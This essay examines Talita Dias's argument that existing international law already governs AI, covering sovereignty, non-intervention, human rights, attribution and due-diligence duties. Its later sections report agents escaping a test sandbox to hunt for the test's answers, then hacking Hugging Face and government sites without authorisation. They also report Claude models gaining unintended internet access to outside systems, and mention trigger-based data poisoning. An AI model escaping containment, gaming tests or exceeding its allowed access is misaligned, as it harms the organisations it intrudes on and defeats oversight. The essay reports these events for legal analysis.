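# Talita Dias's argument that existing international law already governs AI

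## What Dias claims and the legal reasoning behind it

Talita Dias, an international lawyer, argues that existing international law already governs artificial intelligence. In her view, a government that uses an AI system against another country, or lets a company build one at home, is bound by rules older than the technology, and diplomats should work out what those rules require before they draft new ones. Dias qualified as a lawyer in Brazil and took her doctorate at Oxford. According to her Just Security profile, she co-founded the Oxford Process there, a project on how international law protects against cyber operations. She later led research on emerging technologies in the international law programme at Chatham House, a London policy institute, and then ran international policy at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with civil society groups.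 By April 2026 she had moved to the University of Exeter. Exeter Law School's *Human Rights Risks of Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists her as a Senior Research Fellow directing a project on international law and cyber activities in Africa.

### Where international law comes from

There is no world parliament, so states make international law themselves, mostly through treaties and custom. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten, and it binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required (lawyers call that acceptance *opinio juris*). General principles of law, such as good faith, cover some of what treaties and custom do not.

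Nearly all of this law applies to states. Individuals can commit international crimes, but the law mostly doesn't cover companies that train AI models. Dias accepts this in *Governing AI Agents Globally*, her 2025 Just Security article on AI systems that act with little supervision. She writes that international law does not bind companies, though under UN principles they should respect human rights.

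A state that breaks international law must stop and repair the harm. Dias lists three ways to press it to do so, but concedes that there is no central enforcer. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its authority. An injured state can take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law permits as pressure on the state that wronged it. The Security Council can also order measures if none of its permanent members vetoes them.

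### The argument in steps

Dias set out her case with Rashmin Sagoo, director of the international law programme at Chatham House, in *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, published by Just Security on 2 January 2024. Their argument starts from the general rules that already bind every state by treaty or custom. Most of these rules are technology-neutral, meaning that they apply whatever tool a state uses, including tools invented after the rule was made. A state that uses AI to do what such a rule forbids therefore breaks the rule, even if its text doesn't mention AI. The remaining task is evolutionary interpretation, which means reading an existing rule to cover circumstances its makers did not foresee.

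Dias and Sagoo allow for exceptions, since some rules concern a single technology, such as radio broadcasting. They also recognize that interpreting rules takes judgment, because AI's versatility, speed and scale may change what a rule requires in practice. They admit that for now there are more questions than answers.

Their article is short and mostly asserts neutrality rather than proving it. Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias argue for it more fully in an earlier paper about cyber operations, *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* (2022). They argue that a rule reaches as far as its text indicates or, for custom, as far as the underlying practice and *opinio juris* indicate. Where nothing points to a limit, an interpreter may not add one. Freedom of navigation applies only on the high seas because centuries of practice confine it there. The ban on arresting another country's serving head of state has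 no such limit, so it applies wherever and however the arrest takes place. Anyone who wants to exempt a technology from a general rule must therefore show that states have made that exception through a general practice they accept as law.

Not every government reasons this way. Akande and colleagues treat Roy Schondorf, then Israel's Deputy Attorney General, as their most sophisticated opponent. He argued in 2020 that one cannot simply presume that a customary rule from the physical world applies in the cyber domain. Schondorf would first check that the practice behind the rule is closely related to the new activity, and that states did not limit their *opinio juris* to the old setting. This disagreement is central to the debate because a new technology comes with very little state practice in either direction, so the result depends on which side bears the burden. When states are silent,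 the existing rule still applies under Akande and colleagues' approach, while Schondorf's leaves a gap in the law.

Akande and colleagues also answer readers who want evidence for a specific rule. They argue that a lawyer can often deduce it from a general rule already in force, and that this deduction raises a strong presumption, so less state practice is needed to confirm the specific rule. The argument seems persuasive for broadly worded rules. It is weaker for customary rules whose scope states dispute, and the three authors acknowledge that lawyers have not settled which methods of interpretation apply to unwritten law. Treaties have an agreed method in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which directs interpreters to the text, its context and its purpose. Evolutionary interpretation therefore has a firmer legal basis for a human rights treaty than for custom, a difference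 that the 2024 article does not address.

### How far the Nuclear Weapons opinion carries

Dias's main judicial authority, in both 2022 and 2024, is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding but influential statement of the law. The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found no rule that specifically authorised such weapons and none that banned them comprehensively, which left the general rules to govern them.

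In the passages that Akande and colleagues quote, the Court observed that the UN Charter's articles on the use of force mention no particular weapon and so apply to any use of force. Applying international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, was harder to justify. States had developed most of that law before nuclear weapons existed, and the diplomatic conferences of 1949 and 1974–1977 had left the weapons aside. The Court also accepted that nuclear weapons differed in quality as well as quantity from conventional arms. It still applied the law to nuclear weapons, reasoning that excluding them would be incompatible with the humanitarian character of rules that cover weapons of the past, the present and the future.

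The Charter reasoning applies fairly easily to AI, since it involves only reading a rule and finding that it isn't limited to particular technologies. The humanitarian reasoning is narrower because it relies on the purpose of humanitarian law, so it lends little direct support to, say, a broad reading of sovereignty. The Court also relied on the fact that the vast majority of states and writers had no doubt that humanitarian law applied to nuclear weapons. States have expressed comparable agreement about military AI but have said less about other AI.

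Dias and Sagoo anticipate part of this objection. They argue that the law applies whenever it is relevant to what someone does with the technology, and they deny that AI is a weapon or that states should regulate it as one. This argument works for state conduct. If a government uses a language model to sabotage a foreign election, it hardly matters that the same model also has harmless uses.

This reasoning works less well for the making of AI. Governments hold nuclear weapons, whereas companies build and sell most general-purpose AI. The Society for Computers and Law's *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* points out that, until recently, private law such as torts, copyright and contract largely governed the creation and sale of algorithmic systems. International law reaches a private laboratory mainly through duties on the state where it operates, and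 technology-neutrality cannot settle the separate dispute over how much those duties require.

The judges held that humanitarian law applied in full to nuclear weapons, but they left the hardest question unanswered. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, they concluded that using the weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. In the same paragraph, they declined to say whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The Court split seven to seven on that paragraph as a whole, and it passed only on the President's casting vote.

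### Applying is not the same as being enough

Dias argues that international law already applies to AI, which is different from arguing that it can already handle AI. A rule applies to any conduct within its scope, but the rules as a whole may still be inadequate if they are too vague, leave gaps or go unenforced.

Dias and Sagoo therefore write that an AI treaty is "not a given", and that states must better understand how existing law applies to AI before deciding on one. They list questions for states to consider, including whether the present framework is sufficient, whether it leaves some values or vulnerable groups unprotected, and whether it can meet the new risks or needs more detail. They also ask whether a suitable forum for global talks already exists, and how younger people, women and the Global South would get a real say in negotiations. They worry about treaty-making, chiefly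 about delay and diluted standards, but do not rule out an AI treaty. The 2022 paper ends by accepting that states can rewrite the law whenever they agree to, provided they remember that they are not starting from nothing.

Her later work makes the same argument. The 2025 article mentions a call by more than 300 experts and 90 organisations for an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. Dias does not oppose the call and asks only that people not overlook the tools they already have. Her policy brief from the same year, the Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance*, lists weak enforcement and unclear liability among the gaps in the present system.

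In comments on cyber operations to a UN working group in 2020, Germany described existing law, together with voluntary norms, as "currently sufficient". Dias has not made that claim about AI. She argues that existing law applies to it, and a reader could accept all of her reasoning about scope and still want a treaty.

### The cyber precedent

States have already had a version of this argument about computer networks, and Dias and Sagoo offer that experience as a model. It began in Groups of Governmental Experts, small UN panels of officials from selected states. The first group, in 2004, focused on the need for a new legal framework, according to Global Partners Digital (2020), an advocacy organisation. A third group agreed only in 2013 that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to cyberspace. A 2015 group and a 2021 working group open to all UN members confirmed this.

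Experts outside the UN added detail. Specialists convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia wrote the Tallinn Manuals, which restate the law rule by rule with commentary. The Oxford Process gathered international lawyers to state which protections apply to particular targets, such as hospitals. *The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* (2022) discloses that the initiative's host, the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, received funding from Microsoft and the Japanese government for its work on cyber operations. None of these texts is binding, but governments can adopt or dispute what they say.

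Governments then began to publish national positions, which are formal statements, usually from a foreign ministry, of how they think the law applies. Dias, Kubo Mačák and Ágnes Kasper wrote a handbook that guides states through preparing one. As of October 2026, 37 states had published a national position, according to a figure from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cited in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). That is about a fifth of UN members, and most of the 37 are in the global North. The African Union has separately issued a common position for its 55 member states.

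*New study reveals how national cyber positions can shape the future of international law* (Maddern, 2026) reports on research by Mačák, who consulted representatives of almost 50 countries. Mačák found that such national positions can help to interpret treaties and identify custom, but that their precise legal value remains uncertain, and that states that publish nothing have no comparable way to explain what their silence means. The low number of statements is inconvenient for Dias but does not refute her argument, because on her reasoning a general rule applies before anyone publishes a position on it. Someone who shares Schondorf's doubts would consider 37 statements weak evidence of a general practice.

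The process settled that the law applies, but states still disagreed widely about which rules apply and how. Akande and colleagues reported in early 2022 that Britain denied that sovereignty is a separate rule against cyber intrusions, and that Russia and China questioned whether humanitarian law should apply, fearing that it would further militarise cyberspace. Argentina, Israel and Britain rejected a binding duty of due diligence, the standard of reasonable care for judging a state's efforts to prevent harm.

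Part of that last dispute could easily recur with AI. The 2015 UN report listed a standard much like due diligence among "voluntary, non-binding" norms, and Britain took the label as a sign that no binding rule yet existed. Akande and colleagues reply that a recommendation cannot cancel an existing obligation, and the 2021 working group's report supports this. AI also has voluntary principles, including those from UNESCO, the OECD and the G7. A government that wanted to escape a legal duty could cite them in the same way.

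Clarifying existing law has also been slow, though Dias and Sagoo object to treaties partly because they take so long. States took nine years to agree that the law applied at all, and thirteen years later most had still not published a national position.

### How far states accept the premise for AI

Antonio Coco, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, reviews the record in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) and finds a prevailing consensus among states that existing law governs military AI. In 2023, General Assembly Resolution 78/241 affirmed that international law applies to lethal autonomous weapons, and Resolution 79/62 added international criminal law the following year. Resolution 79/239, also from 2024, covers AI in the military domain generally, not only weapons. On Coco's reading, it recognises that international law applies at every stage of a system's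 life, from research through deployment to review after use. These resolutions do not bind states, but they are decent evidence of what governments are prepared to accept.

Coco cautions that neutrality alone is not enough for a commander to determine whether an unpredictable system can distinguish soldiers from civilians, or for a court to determine who is responsible when it fails. States seem to agree, since they have kept working on new rules while affirming the old ones. A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has been negotiating a draft instrument since 2023. When Coco wrote in 2025, it was still unclear whether the draft would become a treaty or non-binding norms would remain the main form of regulation.

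The signals are weaker for civilian AI. The UN has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose remit, as Dias quotes it, includes human rights and human oversight "in a manner that complies with international law". That wording presupposes that international law applies, but does not specify which rules are relevant or what they require.

Lawyers have begun to extend the cyber materials to AI. In September 2026, the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of national positions, real incidents and hypothetical cases, gained a scenario about an AI cyber defence agent that impersonates humanitarian and military organisations during a war. In *Cyber Law Toolkit releases 2026 update and opens call for new scenarios*, Maddern (2026) describes it as an exercise in whether the agent's autonomy and unforeseen behaviour affect the responsibility of the state that deployed it.

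## What states may not do with AI

Dias argues that governments using AI may not violate another state's sovereignty, coerce it in matters it may decide for itself, or violate people's human rights. Lawyers call these negative obligations, meaning duties to refrain from causing harm. These rules apply to any technology, so the hard questions are what each one requires and when a state is responsible for what its software does.

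### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its territory and governmental functions, which other states must respect. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a state violates another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over functions that inherently belong to its government, such as holding elections. As Masahiro Kurosaki explains in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), states that follow the Manual require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with these government functions, so they don't count merely observing a foreign network as a violation.

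In a 2025 Just Security article, Dias writes that states may not, for example, use AI agents to cause physical harm abroad or interfere in another country's democratic processes. If a government's agent breaks into a foreign power station and wrecks a turbine, the damage alone violates sovereignty. If the agent deletes tax records, it causes no physical damage but stops a function of government. Serious damage may also breach the UN Charter's ban on force. According to the International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026), Australia, Estonia, France and the United States, among others, judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force mainly by its consequences.

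Dias also argues that international law protects AI agents that public or private bodies deploy for inherently governmental functions. The law protects the function and gives the agent no rights of its own. A foreign state that disables the agent a ministry uses to pay benefits therefore interferes with those payments, much as if it had locked the clerks out of their office. This argument seems right, though limited.

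Dias's list of governmental functions is harder to accept, because it includes healthcare, education, agriculture, social services, transport and financial services, and in many countries private businesses do much of this work. The list looks more like the sectors that governments call critical infrastructure, and a service can be vital to a country without being governmental. An agent's task is probably a better guide than its sector to whether it is doing the work of government. A ministry's agent that allocates farm subsidies is doing that work, but an agent that runs the irrigation on a private farm or trades shares for an investment bank isn't obviously doing so.

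In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a post of 2 October 2026 on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses the link between the two categories. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and plans to designate them as essential services too. These designations impose duties on operators under domestic law, and van Benthem suggests that they may also affect how obligations based on sovereignty apply. That would help Dias's argument only up to a point, because if a domestic designation were decisive, any government could expand what sovereignty protects by decree.

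Even an AI agent that clearly does government work is only partly protected. Kurosaki points out that a spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, leaves the original running normally, so there is no damage or loss of function. The case for damage or loss of function is stronger when an attacker poisons training data, which can give a model hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. Researchers have shown that $60 would have been enough to poison parts of the datasets behind major models. One can argue that a poisoned model is impaired from the start, but the victim may be unable to prove it for months or years.

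Britain rejects this approach. It calls sovereignty a fundamental concept but considers it too general to yield a specific ban on cyber conduct beyond the ban on intervention. Wright put the government's view on record for the first time in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, a 2018 speech as Attorney General. According to the UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021), any prohibition, in cyberspace or elsewhere, needs a clear basis in custom or in a treaty. On this view, a foreign agent that broke into a ministry's files without coercing anyone would not have violated a rule of sovereignty.

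Most states disagree with Britain, as Lawfare notes, and two old international judgments support them. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not exercise its power in any form in another's territory unless some rule permits it. In 1949 its successor, the International Court of Justice, called respect for territorial sovereignty an essential foundation of relations between independent states. Under Akande and colleagues' approach, Britain must then show that there is an exception for cyberspace. In more recent practice, the African Union's common position treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory as unlawful.

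The states that accept the rule disagree on how much it forbids. Kurosaki places France with the African Union. Most Western states think the rule forbids only acts with harmful effects, and the United States has avoided saying whether the rule exists. Kurosaki thinks custom is moving towards the African Union's view, but accepts that states do not make custom by majority vote. Every government that accepts the rule would therefore agree that Dias's example of physical harm breaks it, but her broader phrase, "undermine the sovereignty of other states", also covers cases on which those governments disagree.

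Kurosaki adds that Britain's position now harms its own interests. Britain describes its AI computing infrastructure as a critical strategic asset, yet its position leaves it without a clear legal ground for calling a quiet intrusion into that infrastructure unlawful. Without a breach of international law, it could not take countermeasures either. This gives Britain a motive to change its position but doesn't show that the position is wrong.

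The British government replies that states can agree that an operation was unlawful without agreeing on why. A paper from the European Society of International Law (ESIL) gives this some support. It describes states condemning cyber operations as violations of international law without specifying which rules the operations broke. This is convenient for diplomats, but it leaves very little evidence of what states think sovereignty forbids.

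### Non-intervention

Nobody seriously disputes the rule on non-intervention, which bans coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself. The usual test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v United States*. The interference must concern a matter that sovereignty leaves to each state, such as its choice of political, economic, social or cultural system, or its foreign policy. It must also be coercive, since the Court called coercion "the very essence" of a prohibited intervention.

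Suppose a government wants the opposition to win an election in a neighbouring country. Weeks before the vote, it uses AI agents to run fifty thousand fake social media accounts. The agents pose as local voters, adapt their messages to whoever replies, and spread an invented story that the prime minister took bribes.

Choosing a government is clearly the neighbour's own decision, so the campaign meets the first element. Coercion is much harder to find. The agents have lied to voters, but the voters still decide how to vote, and the state still holds the election and counts the votes.

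On a narrow definition, coercion means forcing a state to act differently from how it otherwise would. Suella Braverman argued for a broader definition in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech she gave as Britain's Attorney General. On her view, an operation can also be coercive if it deprives a state of control over a matter that it may decide freely, and she was ready to consider this even where nobody can identify a specific act that the operation forced or prevented. But her election examples are attacks on electoral systems, such as tampering with the systems that control the count or making systems malfunction so that people can't register to vote. She also accepted that states may express unwelcome views about each other's politics and carry out routine influencing activities. Using fifty thousand fake voters goes well beyond an ambassador's speech, but it doesn't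 interfere with the electoral systems themselves.

The answer would change if the same accounts told voters that polling day had moved, because some would stay at home and the campaign would then obstruct the election itself. If the agents also broke into the electoral register and deleted names, the campaign would probably meet the narrow definition as well.

In *Handle with Care*, a chapter for a handbook on warfare and AI, Coco and Dias (2024) take a firmer line. They cite accusations that foreign states and others exploited social media recommendation algorithms to spread election disinformation, and write that such operations undermined the victims' right to non-intervention. They don't explain how these operations were coercive. AI does make such campaigns cheaper, larger and more personal, and Braverman would take an operation's overall scale and effect into account. But it isn't obvious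 that persuasion, even when it is dishonest and on a large scale, ever amounts to coercion.

If the victim state can't show coercion, it could argue that the campaign interfered with a governmental function, holding elections. That argument doesn't require coercion under the Tallinn approach, but Britain would reject it, and the defendant could answer that election officials worked undisturbed. The victim state could also argue that the campaign violated the voters' rights.

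### Human rights

Dias relies here mainly on two treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. A state that has joined them must not use AI in ways that violate the rights of people within its jurisdiction, and customary law imposes similar duties. States also have a separate obligation to protect people from others' use of AI. Despite its doubts about sovereignty, the UK government accepts that human rights obligations apply in cyberspace as they do to a state's other activities.

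A state may limit most human rights if the limit has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. A limit is necessary, roughly, if no milder measure would have achieved the aim, and proportionate if its benefit justifies the harm to the person.

Coco and Dias mention AI systems that rated teachers from their students' predicted test results, using calculations nobody could explain. Good teachers lost their jobs as a result. A public authority running such a system should easily meet the early parts of the legal test, because a statute can authorise the system and better teaching is a legitimate aim. It would be harder to show that dismissing a particular teacher was necessary and proportionate.

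Coco and Dias think many AI systems fail at this point, partly because of the data they use. Some systems judge people by proxies, which are features with no direct or causal link to what the system is meant to assess, such as someone's browsing history in a credit score. Some systems use data about other people, as facial recognition does when developers train it on strangers' photographs. In either case, the state restricts a person's rights because of a statistical pattern that may not hold for that person.

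If nobody can explain how an AI system reached its output, a court can't properly check whether the resulting restriction was lawful, and the person affected can't effectively contest it. This also threatens the separate right to an effective remedy.

The point about opacity is stronger than the point about proxies, because the state has to justify the restriction and will struggle to justify a decision it can't explain. Officials relied on proxies, such as a minimum driving age, long before machine learning, and some restrictions based on them are proportionate because the proxy is accurate enough or the stakes are low enough. Coco and Dias say only that the restrictions are "often" unnecessary or disproportionate. They suggest that meaningful human control may be essential, but they also warn of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. Human review adds little protection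 if the official approves every recommendation in a few seconds.

How far these duties reach abroad is disputed. The civil and political covenant refers to individuals within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and the United States has long read this as excluding people outside its territory. Dias writes that the duties apply within a state's borders and "arguably" beyond them. In the chapter, she and Coco rely on functional control, the idea that a state owes duties to people abroad when it controls whether they can enjoy a particular right, even if it controls neither them nor the place where they live. They cite a 2018 comment by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant. The comment is not binding and concerns the right to life, so extending it to other rights requires further argument.

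Functional control works quite well for surveillance, because a government whose agent reads a foreigner's email has direct power over that person's privacy. It works less well for the fake election accounts. The government behind them has influenced what voters believe, but it hasn't clearly controlled whether they can form an opinion or vote.

### When a state answers for what an AI system does

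A state breaches these prohibitions only through its own conduct. Attribution is the legal test for whether conduct counts as a state's own, and the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and of anyone who acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. Braverman noted that such actors can include a ransomware gang or a corporation.

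These rules are hard to apply to AI agents. In her 2025 Just Security article, Dias writes that agents' actions are "not directly attributable to a state". She adds that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, but agents may behave unpredictably. On a quick reading, this seems to give governments an excuse to let an agent do what they would not order an official to do.

Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* starts from a similar premise but reaches a less worrying conclusion. She argues that the law attributes only human conduct to states, so a state is responsible for a machine's output only if a human act or omission helped to cause the breach. But she finds that the use of today's systems can always be traced to human choices. When a soldier uses image recognition as a visual aid and can see the target directly,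 the law attributes the soldier's conduct to the state. An air defence system in automatic mode leaves its operator almost no time to intervene, so Boutin looks to the officials who decided to deploy it and set the limits within which it fires.

Many systems fall between these cases. Software may recommend so many targets so quickly that the officer who approves them can't really assess them. Boutin would then base the state's responsibility on either the officer's conduct or the decision to adopt the system, depending on how much control the officer had. She also considers future systems so independent that no human conduct would be closely enough connected to the breach. A lawyer could treat such a system as acting on the state's instructions, but Boutin is wary of this because it implies that machines are legal agents. She concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states.

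The two positions are closer than they look, because Dias's word "directly" does not rule out Boutin's indirect route through the officials. Boutin writes about armed forces but says that many of her arguments apply more widely, and a benefits ministry that deploys an agent makes the same kind of choice as a general who deploys one. Her account requires that the decision to deploy caused the breach, which a government can more easily dispute the further the agent strays from what its deployers could have anticipated.

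Foreseeability matters less for the prohibitions than Dias's remark suggests. Boutin notes that state responsibility does not generally require intent or fault unless the particular rule does, as the ban on genocide does. So it matters whether the rules on sovereignty and non-intervention contain a mental element. Intervention requires coercion, which is hard to imagine happening by accident, so if a state's AI agent accidentally knocked out a foreign election website, that would probably not be an intervention. It could still violate sovereignty if that rule depends only on effects.

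In the EJIL: Talk! post, van Benthem asks what follows if a model that a state uses for its own defence carries out an operation against another state without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. She sets aside the British objection and assumes that the obligation to respect sovereignty exists. She then looks to national positions on cyberspace for the elements of that obligation, including whether it requires intent.

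In Dias's examples, the technical part of the scenario has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that develops computational tools, and in late September news reports revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. OpenAI called this "misaligned model activity". If a government agency had deployed the same agent, it might well have violated Australia's sovereignty. But the prohibition applies only to state conduct, and the actions of a private company like OpenAI count as state conduct only if a state instructed, directed or controlled them.

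## What states must do to prevent harm from AI

Dias argues that a state may be responsible for failing to prevent a private company's AI agent from breaking into computers abroad, even though the break-in is not the state's own conduct. Lawyers use the term "positive obligations" for duties to act to protect others from harm. Coco and Dias set out these obligations for AI in *Handle with Care*, which they wrote in 2021 and published in 2024.

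Coco and Dias's account depends on due diligence, the standard of reasonable care. Governments and scholars have called it a principle, an obligation in its own right and a standard of conduct, but Coco and Dias think the label matters less than what states have to do. They treat due diligence as a standard within many separate duties, which they call a "patchwork". Most of these duties require effort rather than a particular outcome, so a state that takes every reasonable step to prevent a genocide has met its duty of prevention even if the genocide happens. A few require a specific act, such as an environmental impact assessment. A lawyer who accuses a state of carelessness about AI therefore has to name a particular duty and show what care it required.

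### Two general duties

Dias argues that two of the existing duties to prevent harm apply to any kind of activity. One is the Corfu Channel principle, under which a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. It is named after a 1949 International Court of Justice judgment about mines in Albanian waters, which had damaged British warships and killed 44 sailors. The Court held that Albania should have announced the minefield and warned the approaching ships (Kenny 2023).

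Under the no-harm principle, a state must take feasible steps to prevent significant harm crossing from its territory into another state. Its best-known source is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which concerned air pollution that drifted from Canada into the United States.

| | Corfu Channel principle | No-harm principle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An act contrary to another state's rights, whoever commits it | A risk of significant cross-border harm, even from a lawful activity |
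| Knowledge | The state knew or should have known of the act | It is enough that scientific developments reveal the risk |
| Gravity of harm | No separate threshold | More than detectable, but not necessarily serious |
| Moment of breach | The act occurs and the state has not taken reasonable steps | The harm occurs and the state fails to compensate the victim |

The no-harm principle requires states to take care when there is a small chance of disaster as well as when there is a large chance of lesser harm. Coco and Dias therefore want states to take the utmost care wherever AI controls power systems, particularly in nuclear facilities.

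Their account of when a state breaches the no-harm principle is odd, because if the breach comes only when the state fails to pay, a reckless state that compensates its neighbour has done nothing wrong. That resembles a rule of liability more than a duty of care. Kenny describes the equivalent rule in environmental law as an obligation of conduct, which a state breaches by not making its best efforts. Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, also wants lawyers to separate these ideas. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), he suggests treating no-harm as the broad foundation, prevention as its elaboration in environmental law, and due diligence as the test of whether a state has complied.

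What counts as harm is also unclear. The Commission's 2001 draft articles on the subject cover only physical uses of territory with physical effects abroad. Coco and Dias reply that the principle is older than environmental law, with roots in disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and that practice has recognised some non-physical harm, including anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. But those examples mostly follow from a physical danger, so they only modestly support a claim over stolen data.

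### Duties to protect people, in peace and war

Under human rights law, a state must protect people within its jurisdiction from violations by others, including companies and foreign governments. Coco and Dias say this duty covers every objectively foreseeable violation, so a risk is enough to trigger it. The state need only do what it reasonably can, but it must at least set up the minimal apparatus for doing so. If all it can do about a technology company is regulate AI and hold violators to account, it must do that. To protect the right to life, it must also look for possible violations, investigate them and punish those responsible.

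This duty mostly protects people within a state's own borders. If an AI agent copies the records of someone in another country, that person would have to show that the agent's home state had functional control over their privacy. This is harder to show when a private company ran the agent.

International humanitarian law adds a duty to "ensure respect" for its rules, which appears in the first article of all four 1949 Geneva Conventions. Coco and Dias interpret this duty as binding even states that are not at war, and as covering private companies over which a state has authority or reasonable influence, even abroad. On their reading, a government whose companies sell targeting software would have to act before any fighting started. Boutin likewise considers that a state developing or buying a military system can be responsible for failing to ensure that the system complies with the law.

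Once fighting starts, commanders must do everything feasible to verify targets, and must call off an attack when a target turns out to be civilian. A commander who has no time to override an AI system will struggle to comply. The defending side also has duties, which might include warning its own population about the dangers of AI systems used nearby.

States must also review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. Many lawyers regard this duty as customary, which would extend it to other states. A reviewer needs to consider normal and expected uses, but not every conceivable misuse. Coco and Dias argue that a system that keeps learning needs periodic review because its behaviour may change after approval. They also argue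 that weapons without human control would probably fail review.

According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. A secret review could satisfy Article 36, so states may still be complying, but other governments have no way to check.

### An agent that escapes during a test

Events in 2026 are a good test of the two general principles. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had left an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the test's answers. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. A configuration error had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have. The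 earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The Hugging Face break-in was domestic, since a US model hacked an American company (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). But OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki site in May, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Australian government website is a second cross-border case.

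Applying Coco and Dias's tests to an escaped agent extends their argument, and they have not endorsed the results. They wrote long before any of this, and their closest remark is that testing AI-powered robots in one state might breach the no-harm principle if it causes significant harm in another.

Suppose a company in state A tests an agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes, enters the systems of a freight company in state B, copies customer records and disables the booking system for two days. State A's government did not order the test or know about it.

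Under the Corfu Channel principle, state B must identify an act contrary to its own rights. The company can't breach the rule on sovereignty because it isn't a state, but the principle also covers acts by private parties. One way to apply it is to ask whether the break-in would have violated state B's rights if state A had carried it out. Most Western states would probably say yes, because the booking system lost its function. Britain would not, and many other governments would also hesitate if the agent had only copied the records.

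State B must then show that state A's government, not just the company, knew of the break-in or should have known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports warning signs inside a company, but these put a government on notice only if somebody passes them on. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its incidents. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to report only "critical safety incidents", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk.

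If state A had similar laws, it could say that it knew nothing. State B could answer that state A should have known, and that state A's own reporting threshold had kept it from finding out. The requirement of a minimum governmental apparatus supports state B's argument, but Coco and Dias don't specify whether that apparatus includes incident reporting. State B's case becomes much easier to make once it tells state A what is happening. State A must then take reasonable steps to stop the agent, such as ordering the company to shut it down and hand over its logs.

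State A's knowledge is easier to establish under the no-harm principle, because state B need only show that science had revealed the risk, not that state A knew of this particular test. It doesn't matter that the test was lawful. The harm is harder to establish, because although two days of lost bookings are certainly detectable and probably significant, the 2001 draft articles would not cover economic losses without a physical effect. Coco and Dias would count the copied records too, since they give the extraction of private data as an example of significant harm. On their account, state A could still avoid a breach by making sure that the freight company received compensation.

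If a government runs the test itself, the prohibitions on state conduct would apply directly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in an experiment. Britain could not attribute that test to a private company.

### What a careful state would do

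Coco and Dias list measures that could count as diligent behaviour. They call the list "by no means exhaustive" and accept that the duties do not prescribe exact means. Their choice of "must", "should" or "may" therefore matters, and it varies a good deal between measures.

Dias says that states must pass clear and comprehensive laws before authorising AI that may foreseeably affect human rights within their jurisdiction. States must also give people access to justice and an effective remedy, which includes telling them that AI was used and giving them the information they need. States bound by Article 36 must also review the legality of new weapons.

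Coco and Dias recommend impact assessments and independent audits. A state "should" assess a system throughout its life, including its training data, its accuracy, its behaviour in unexpected circumstances and the ways third parties might misuse it. The results should lead to technical safeguards, such as a mechanism that shuts the system down when a critical safety feature degrades. They also suggest that states consider a moratorium on fully automated weapons.

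Dias writes that states "should, and in some cases must" pass laws requiring meaningful human control over AI, but elsewhere she says only that some human control may be a sign of diligence. She accepts that harmless uses may need none. Where oversight matters, she wants a trained person with the expertise and independence to overrule the machine.

Some of the advice is out of date. Coco and Dias advise states to avoid machine learning when nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, and perhaps to return to symbolic algorithms, which programmers can understand and verify more easily. Today that would rule out practically every AI agent. They also present testing as a safeguard, but in 2026 the tests themselves caused the harm.

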